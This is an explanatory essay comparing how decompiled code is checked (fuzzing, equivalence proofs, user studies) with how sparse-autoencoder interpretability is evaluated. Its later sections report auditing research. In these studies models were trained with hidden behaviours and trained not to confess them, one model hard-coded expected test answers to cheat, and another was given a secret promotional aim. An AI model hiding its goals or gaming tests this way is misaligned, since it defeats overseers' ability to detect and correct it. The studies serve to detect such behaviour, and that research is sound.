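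## Tests that run or alter the recovered version

An analyst who wants to patch an old program without its source code needs decompiled code that works. The loosest check is whether a compiler accepts the code. A stricter one is whether the recompiled code passes a set of tests, and the strictest is a proof that it behaves the same as the original on every input. None of these checks requires the original variables and types, which makes this kind of checking attractive for neural networks, where nobody knows the true features.

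### Code that compiles but behaves differently

Raw decompiler output often fails to compile because it contains placeholders such as `undefined4`. Newer tools have a language model rewrite that output or translate the machine code directly. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, tested eight such systems. For each function, they ran the original under a fuzzer, a program that generates varied inputs and keeps those that reach new code. They then ran the recompiled version on the same inputs and compared return values, memory writes, global variables and crashes. These are some of the results for 291 library functions from GitHub:

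| Tool | Compiled | Matched the original on every input | Differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 28% |
| DeGPT with a newer model, rewriting Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% | 5% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 3% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% | 9% |

LLM4Decompile's output compiled for more functions than Ghidra's, but it preserved the behaviour of fewer. It behaved differently from the original on 82 functions, and on 77 of those Ghidra's output had either matched the original or failed to compile.

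The ranking was different on 287 functions with known security flaws. Ghidra's output rarely compiled, because these functions use project-specific types. LLM4Decompile matched the original on 38 per cent of them and Ghidra on 27 per cent. But 25 of LLM4Decompile's 183 compiled versions no longer crashed on the input that triggers the flaw, which never happened with Ghidra. An analyst who tested one of those 25 versions could wrongly conclude that the program was safe.

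Liu and colleagues trace many of the differences to language models' tendency to invent fields, types or function calls where Ghidra leaves a visible placeholder. Among compiled GitHub functions, 53 per cent of those with an invented name behaved differently, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Difficult functions may lead to both inventions and errors, so this doesn't prove that the inventions caused the errors.

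Ordinary tests miss some of these errors. Of 12,133 recompiled functions that passed every test supplied with their benchmark, 4.9 per cent differed on the fuzzed inputs. One example is `decode6`, which converts an index into x and y coordinates in a grid. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end. The source has a constant 6 for the normal width and a variable for the width of the current band, but SK2Decompile merged them into one variable. In a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the last band is band 2 and has four columns, so index 100 gives:

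```
original:  x = 6·2 + (100 − 6·2·8) mod 4 = 12 + 0 = 12
merged:    x = 4·2 + (100 − 4·2·8) mod 4 =  8 + 0 =  8
```

All ten supplied tests passed because none reached the last band. On the fuzzed inputs, the merged version matched only 70 times out of 100. Fuzzing can miss inputs too, so the match rates in the table are upper limits.

### Proving equivalence with Faultless

Covering every input requires analyzing the code instead of running it on examples. *Faultless* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2026) does this with symbolic execution. It gives two functions the same symbols as inputs, such as x instead of 5, and builds formulas for what each function returns, writes to memory and passes to other functions. A solver then looks for values that make the formulas differ. If one function returns 2x and the other x + x, no such value exists, so the results are equal.

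Loops need an extra step because they can run any number of times. Faultless first checks that the loop variables agree before the first pass. It then assumes they agree at the start of a pass and tries to prove they still agree at the end. If both steps succeed, the variables agree on every pass.

No method can decide equivalence for all programs, so Faultless leaves many correct functions unproved. It proved that the source function and its decompilation were equivalent in 51 per cent of pairs from unoptimised code, and in 43 to 45 per cent from optimised code. Wrong approvals were much rarer. In another experiment, 107 functions written by a neural decompiler failed their unit tests. Faultless crashed on 31 of these and judged six of the other 76 equivalent to the original. For one of those six, the unit test was at fault.

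An analyst usually has no source code to compare with, so Faultless can also compare a language model's version with the output of a conventional decompiler. That output has predictable type errors, which Faultless can be set to ignore. For example, it can treat all integers as mathematical integers with no fixed size. An "equivalent" verdict under these settings therefore applies to the algorithm and leaves the types largely unchecked.

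Dramko and colleagues also used Faultless to give feedback to GPT-5.5. On unoptimised code, up to three rounds of feedback raised the share of functions that Faultless could prove equivalent to the Hex-Rays output from 73.5 to 92.1 per cent. The share it could prove equivalent to the original source rose only from 55.9 to 58.2 per cent. Some feedback corrected real mistakes, such as a missing function call. But GPT-5.5 also began copying Hex-Rays, for instance by changing the field access `root->left` back to `*(long*)(a1 + 8)`. This made equivalence easier to prove but removed the struct the model was supposed to recover.

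### Repairing a function inside the original program

*PCodeTrans* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a recompiled function by putting it back into the original program. The tool overwrites the start of the old function with a jump to the new one, which it connects to the program's existing global variables and functions. It then runs the program's own test suite. Everything else is unchanged, so a new failure must come from the replacement.

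A language model repairs the functions that fail. If a memory checker finds an invalid access, the model receives the checker's report. Otherwise, PCodeTrans runs both versions, pauses them at matching points and compares their variables and branches. It then shows the model where the two runs diverged, which is much more useful than reporting only that a test failed.

On GNU Coreutils, a collection of Unix utilities, the share of functions that compiled and passed the tests rose from 66 per cent for raw Hex-Rays output to 99.6 per cent, and from 55 to 97 per cent for stripped binaries. This check doesn't cover functions that the test suite never runs, so these figures don't establish equivalence on every input.

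Some of the repaired errors were mistakes about types and boundaries. In one function, Hex-Rays typed a signed byte as unsigned. The code tests whether the byte is below zero, which an unsigned byte never is, so a branch stopped running. In another, Hex-Rays split a 28-byte buffer into a 24-byte array and a separate integer. A called function fills all 28 bytes, and the original then reads 16,893 from the last four. The recompiled version read 0 because its integer was no longer part of the buffer. The language model restored the 28-byte array.

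### Correct behaviour with the wrong types

Other type errors never affect behaviour. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) shows a function that finds two factors of a number and stores them in the first two elements of an integer array. The paper's neural decompiler produced a version that behaves correctly but stores the factors in an invented image struct with fields called `cols` and `rows`. Both versions write to the first four bytes of the data and then the next four, so no input to the function can reveal the mistake. But a reader would think the function had something to do with images.

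Recompilation is better at exposing false splits than false groups. When a decompiler splits a buffer, the compiler may place the pieces apart, which breaks any code that accesses memory across them. Code that uses two variables separately still works if the decompiler wrongly puts them in one struct, because the compiler just keeps them at a fixed distance. The merge in `decode6` changed behaviour only because the program needed both values at once and the new version stored just one.

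### Splicing a reconstruction into the network

Interpretability researchers can run a decomposition in much the same way. They stop the network at one layer, replace the activation x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and let the remaining layers continue. The usual measure is the added loss:

```
added loss = loss with x̂ − loss with x
```

The replacement runs inside the original system, as a function does in PCodeTrans, so any change in the output comes from the reconstruction. Unlike explained variance, this test gives more weight to errors that affect the network's predictions.

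The added loss can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment that spliced an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. In an experiment on GPT-2 Small, reconstructions lowered performance by 10 per cent when the SAE was trained on data for the task, and by 40 per cent when it was trained on general text.

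Researchers often convert the added loss into a percentage by comparing it with the loss when they set the whole activation to zero. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the spliced loss is 3.5 and the loss with zeros is 8.0. The SAE has then recovered (8.0 − 3.5)/(8.0 − 3.0) = 90 per cent of the loss. This percentage is high mainly because zeroing an entire layer's activation raises the loss so much. An increase of 0.5 still means that the network typically gives the correct next token only about 61 per cent of its former probability (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61).

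Averages also hide rare failures, much as the supplied tests for `decode6` never reached the last band. If omitting a feature adds 5 to the loss on just 1 token in 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. A researcher who cares about that feature has to test on text that contains it.

A perfect splice doesn't show that the latents are right. A dictionary with one latent for every data point would splice perfectly, and so would any SAE if researchers added its reconstruction errors back, as they do with transcoders in a local replacement model.

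### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Researchers can test one supposed variable by changing it and leaving the rest of the activation alone. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replace the variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run. They then check whether the new output matches the prediction of the algorithm they think the network follows.

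Suppose the algorithm for adding two-digit numbers is to add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and carry a one if the ones digits make ten or more:

| Run | Problem | Carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27 + 64 | 1 | 91 |
| Source | 18 + 11 | 0 | 29 |
| Base with the source's carry | 27 + 64 | 0 | 81 (predicted) |

If the network outputs 81 after the swap, the researchers have some evidence that they changed the carry. If it still outputs 91, they changed nothing that affects this answer. If it outputs 29, they probably transferred the whole problem and not just the carry.

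When the carry lies along a single direction d of length one, the edited activation is

```
x′ = x_base + (d·x_source − d·x_base) d
```

which changes the component along d and nothing perpendicular to it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a common way to find such directions, called distributed alignment search. The network stays fixed while training adjusts the direction, or a subspace of several dimensions, until swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which they do. If the predictions hold for every pair in the dataset, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network on that dataset.

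The accuracy should be compared with a baseline of about 50 per cent, which is what an edit that never did anything would score. If the ones digits are random, 45 per cent of problems involve a carry, so two random problems have the same carry about half the time, and in those cases a swap should change nothing.

A good edit also has to leave other information unchanged. RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, tests this with several facts about the same thing, such as a city's country and language. Suppose researchers replace the country in the model's activation for Paris with the country from its activation for Tokyo. The model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing scores for frozen SAEs come from this kind of test. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. An edit that replaces the entire activation scores about the same,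 because it changes every fact.

RAVEL therefore tests boundaries more directly than a splice does, since it penalises a piece for being too large as well as for missing the fact. But a network may compute the language from the country. Changing only the country could then correctly change both answers, so a low score would not prove that the boundary was wrong.

### Maps that fit an algorithm to any network

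A variable may not lie along a straight direction, so some researchers allow more flexible maps between activations and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from each layer.

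This is because each activation then identifies its input exactly, so a flexible enough map can use it as a key in a lookup table. For each swap, the map can find the output that the algorithm predicts and supply an activation that makes the network produce it. The outputs can therefore match the algorithm's predictions even if only the map, and not the network, implements the algorithm.

This also happened in experiments. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, flexible maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that had never learned the task. On a simpler task that compares pairs of inputs, however, one of the three algorithms stayed near 50 per cent whichever map the researchers used, apparently because even the most flexible map was too small.

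The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model that could do the naming task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet shown a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But small recurrent networks have such representations, so a linear search could miss real variables. Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and a good interchange score can't confirm that assumption.

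Flexible maps can succeed on new inputs, even though a lookup table shouldn't generalise. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, but the flexible maps in their experiments still succeeded on new input pairs. A stronger test would use a different kind of input, such as sentences with another structure. Researchers should also run the same search on a network with random weights, because a method that succeeds there has supplied at least part of the algorithm.

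### A carry that the network may not use

Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe cases where a swap works by joining two unrelated directions. Suppose coordinate p is 1 for problems with a carry and −1 for the rest, but later layers ignore it. Coordinate q can raise or lower the answer by ten, but is 0 on every normal problem. A search could choose the diagonal between them:

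```
d    = (1, 1)/√2
base = (1, 0),  source = (−1, 0)
x′   = (1, 0) − √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)
```

The swap sets q to −1, so the answer falls from 91 to 81, as the carry algorithm predicts. The reverse swap raises the answer by 10, and a swap between problems with the same carry leaves it unchanged. Interchange accuracy is perfect, although the network never uses p to set q.

Sutter and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. They couldn't find the carry with ordinary distributed alignment search, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found a plane in which swaps had the predicted effect. One direction in the plane separated problems with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. When they removed the whole plane, the model still solved 98.8 per cent of problems, compared with 99.1 per cent normally. This is strong evidence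 that normal addition doesn't depend on the plane, but it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. In an earlier paper, Makelov and colleagues called swaps like the one above illusions because they use a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature may lie partly along ignored directions, so using one doesn't make a swap wrong. That reply is fair, but it doesn't justify the swap in the example with p and q. There, swapping either coordinate alone has no effect, and q never carries information about the problem in a normal run. Researchers can check for both signs before they conclude they have found a variable.

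### From a whole reconstruction to one boundary

When a splice leaves the output unchanged, the reconstruction has kept everything the network needed on the tested inputs, but many different decompositions could keep the same information. In the earlier example with activations (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the dictionary of two unit vectors and the one that also includes the diagonal both add no loss.

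A swap can distinguish the two dictionaries. Suppose the base is (1,1), the source is (1,0), and we replace only the value of the latent for (0,1). In the two-latent dictionary, that value falls from 1 to 0, and the activation becomes (1,0). In the larger dictionary, the diagonal latent alone represents (1,1), so the latent for (0,1) is already 0 and the swap changes nothing. A prediction that this latent controls the second coordinate would therefore hold in the two-latent dictionary but fail in the larger one.

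But a researcher who thinks that "both at once" is a separate variable would swap the diagonal. That changes (1,1) to (0,0), and a neuron computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) falls from 1 to 0, as this second theory predicts. Each dictionary passes a test based on its own account of the network. The two-latent dictionary has one advantage, because its swap produces an activation that occurs in the data, while (0,0) never does. The case for either boundary would be stronger if its predictions also held for other neurons and for inputs that weren't used to find it.

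## Studies of people who use the output

The neural decompiler that stored two factors in an invented image struct wrote code that runs correctly, so the mistake matters only to a reader. Researchers have to test people to find out how much names and types help. They can measure whether people like the output, understand it, or complete a task with it, and the results can differ.

### Decompiled code with and without added names

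In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 people with reverse engineering experience: 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person. Each participant read four functions of at most 50 lines. For each function, the study randomly showed them either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with names and types from DIRTY. They answered two questions per function, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line, and then rated how much the names and types had helped.

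DIRTY made no measurable difference to how many answers were correct. Yang and colleagues estimated its effect on the log-odds of a correct answer as −0.074, with a standard error of 0.227. For a question that a participant has an even chance of getting right, this gives a 95 per cent interval of:

```
log-odds:  −0.074 ± 1.96 × 0.227   =  −0.52 to 0.37
chance:    1/(1 + e^0.52) ≈ 37%   to   1/(1 + e^−0.37) ≈ 59%
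```

So DIRTY could have helped or hurt by a fair amount. A study of this size would detect a rise from 50 to 65 per cent about four times in five, but would usually miss a rise to 55. Participants took an estimated 26 seconds longer per question with DIRTY. That difference wasn't significant either, but the interval suggests that any time saving was at most about seven seconds.

The results also varied a lot between functions:

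| Function | DIRTY's output | Result with DIRTY |
|---|---|---|
| Visits every node of a tree | Swapped the labels of two inputs | Nearly half got one question wrong, against almost nobody without DIRTY |
| Finds an element in an array | Named a plausible struct with the wrong layout | Correct answers to one question took over three and a half minutes longer |
| Joins two file paths | Labelled one input as a string | More correct answers, in about the same time |
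| Copies a buffer and can negate it | Types that many participants rated as a hindrance | More correct answers, and faster ones |

In the tree function, DIRTY labelled a function pointer as data and the data as a comparison function. A reader could see that the labels were wrong because the code calls the input labelled as data. Participants who checked how the code used each input answered correctly, while those who relied on the names did not. In the array function, the wrong layout made a pointer to an array look like a field called `size`. The plain output showed only an address calculation, but an experienced analyst would recognise it as access to an array inside a struct.

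Participants clearly preferred DIRTY's names to those of Hex-Rays, which are mostly placeholders such as `a1`, but they didn't rate DIRTY's types significantly higher. Participants who answered incorrectly tended to rate the types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did, although the correlation was weak. A developer who relied on ratings alone could therefore make the output more popular without making it easier to understand.

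Developers usually score a naming tool by how closely its names match those in the source code. Yang and colleagues compared several such scores with their participants' results. On most of the scores, greater similarity went with slower answers. Jaccard similarity, which measures overlap in short character sequences, also went with more mistakes, while BERTScore, which is meant to compare meanings, went with fewer. But the study used only four functions, each with one value per score, so a single function with accurate names and hard questions could produce such a correlation. The results give no reason to treat similarity as a measure of comprehension, but they can't show that accurate names slow people down.

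### An earlier study with larger effects

Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware*, found much larger differences. They asked 21 students and nine professional malware analysts to do six tasks on code from real malware, using three decompilers: Hex-Rays, the researchers' earlier tool DREAM, and a more readable version called DREAM++. These were the average scores:

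| Decompiler | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays | 38% | 61% |
| DREAM | 51% | 79% |
| DREAM++ | 70% | 85% |

Students solved three times as many tasks with DREAM++ as with Hex-Rays, and professionals solved 1.5 times as many. Besides changing names, DREAM++ removes redundant variables, simplifies expressions and rewrites loops in familiar forms. One of the functions in the study generates web addresses by alternating consonants and vowels. Hex-Rays put the string of consonants in an integer and calculated positions in the output string from raw memory addresses. DREAM++ printed two strings and a short loop that picks letters from each in turn. Better types were part of the improvement, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the simpler code.

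The sample was large enough to show a gap of 23 points or more between DREAM++ and Hex-Rays. It was too small to support much of a conclusion about the six-point gap between DREAM and DREAM++ among professionals, since one of the nine professionals who finished scoring 50 points higher would be enough to produce it. Eight of the 17 professionals who started dropped out. If they left because they found the tasks hard, the averages come from a more capable group than the one that started.

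### How experts choose what to read

Yang's participants each received a short function to read, but an analyst with a whole program must first find the function that matters. Yona, the reverse engineer whose call Nanda wrote up, considers full decompilation a massive waste of time. Beginners follow every register and memory access, while experts guess what the program is doing and look only for the few facts that would confirm or refute it. For example, someone studying how Photoshop checks serial numbers knows that a wrong number makes a message appear. They can pause the program whenever it opens a message box, then see which functions led to that call.

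In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace a recent project and saw much the same approach. All 16 began by looking for an overview, and 15 listed the program's text strings and library calls. They then scanned the parts that looked promising and tested specific guesses, which 13 of the engineers did by running the code. They read the code line by line only when it was simple or hard to run. Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common each habit is, and retracing a finished project may make the work look tidier than it was.

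One participant wanted to know whether a program could read a variable, x, before writing to it. The participant followed each path through the relevant function only until it wrote to x. Two paths never did, but both returned −1, which made the program exit before it read x. The participant could ignore everything else in the function.

An SAE, by contrast, decomposes every activation at its layer, whatever the research question. Few of its latents will matter for any one question, so researchers need a way to find them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes *SAEfarer*, a tool that lets users rank latents by how often the model makes mistakes on the inputs that activate them. A pilot with five PhD students assessed the tool's usability, but not whether it helped them understand the model.

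Full coverage is most useful when the researcher doesn't know where to look, as in a search for a hidden flaw. Software analysts can start from strings and library calls, but the middle layers of a network have no such labels. A complete list of latents could serve as an index if the descriptions are reliable.

Detail still matters after an analyst has found the right place in the code. Yona points out that a vulnerability may depend on whether a function takes a short or a long integer. A decomposition that is good enough to find a computation may therefore be too coarse to explain it.

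### Scoring descriptions automatically

An SAE has far too many latents for people to describe by hand. Researchers instead show a language model some texts that activate a latent and ask it what they have in common. Another model, or the same one, then tests the description. Kim and colleagues used three tests, each with a score of 0.5 for guessing:

- In detection, the model uses the description to pick out texts that activate the latent from random texts that don't.
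- In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activated the latent or random ones.
- The embedding test needs no judge. It measures whether the description is closer in meaning to activating texts than to others.

Language models seem to apply such tests much as people do. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the process on 30 latents. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 per cent of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. This supports using a model as the judge, but a description can still pass even if the latent has no single meaning, as with the imagined latent for Socrates and Los Angeles.

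Kim and colleagues found that scores do miss many such latents. Three interpretability researchers used the team's tool to sort 16,384 latents from an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, partly by hand and partly with a classifier trained on their choices. The team then compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents. Sorting by scores alone accepted 58 per cent of the noisy latents, those with no coherent pattern, as well explained and labelled only 10 per cent as noisy. The three researchers' sessions labelled 67 to 87 per cent of them correctly.

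However, the experts were worse than the scores at recognising well-explained latents. Overall, each expert's session scored 0.37 to 0.41 on a version of F1 that weights all categories equally, barely above the 0.36 for scores alone. Combining all three experts raised this to 0.62. Much of the weakness came from the classifier, since the labels the experts assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65. The reference labels came from one of the paper's authors working with Claude Opus 4.8, so they are not independent ground truth. They also cover mostly difficult latents, so the 58 per cent may not apply to the whole SAE.

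Descriptions can also influence the people who check them. One expert read the generated descriptions before the activating texts and later reversed three judgements. The two experts who read the texts first did not have this problem. DIRTY's users made a similar mistake when they accepted its labels without checking the code.

### Finding a planted flaw

A more demanding test is whether latents help someone find a problem they didn't know about. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained them not to confess. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

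With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which didn't use activations, raised this to 58 per cent by having another language model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

SAEs did help in some cases. On one of the models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with an SAE. Latents related to AI governance led it to ask about specific policies. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to show a tool succeeding, and three other tools did better on it, with 14 or 15 successes each.

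In another case, the agent didn't use the evidence its tool gave it. A model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A more capable agent might do better, but the latents described only the subject of the problems, not the cheating.

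*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives stronger evidence that latents can contain the answer. The researchers trained models to promote an invented dessert, Lunaria Mousse, or to pursue other odd aims. Some latents responded most strongly to text that named the dessert. In one comparison, the first relevant latent from an ordinary SAE ranked 12th, and an auditor could easily read that far down the list. But the ranking came from comparing activations that showed the planted aim with controls, and an auditor who doesn't know the aim can't make that comparison.

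Researchers may also give a tool credit for what the model would have said anyway. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by giving the same questions and answers to methods with and without access to the network's internals. When the model explained its decisions truthfully, prompting it worked at least as well as every method that used internals.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe one such game played by people, in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. So people can complete the task, but with only four teams it is hard to measure how much any one tool contributed.

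### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to see in activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore tested tools on behaviours that had not been planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was given a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and answered that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`. It had apparently relied on the names rather than the code, much as some of DIRTY's users did.

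The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims that a particular change to the prompt would change Gemma's behaviour. They designed half of the claims to be true, before the final filters. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation, could request up to five sets of SAE latents with descriptions, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one.

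Access to the SAE changed AUROC by −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders didn't help either. The result was the same with other predictor models, with more tool calls, and after an overnight search for better prompts. Because the study used over a thousand claims, it is much better evidence against a large benefit from these tools than Yang's 273 graded answers are against a large benefit from added names.

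The tools changed the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Karvonen and colleagues suggest why planted flaws give better results. Training a model to keep a secret word, for example, can make that word active even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so an auditor only has to notice that it doesn't belong. In the `randomNum` case, the names that caused the mistake were already in the prompt. The predictor needed to know that they caused it, which a list of active latents doesn't show.

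Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the connection is missing from activations or current tools fail to extract it. If it is missing, a tool would also need the weights or the circuits that link one latent to another. The researchers didn't let the predictor change activations, since that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies to reading latents, not to using them to choose an intervention.
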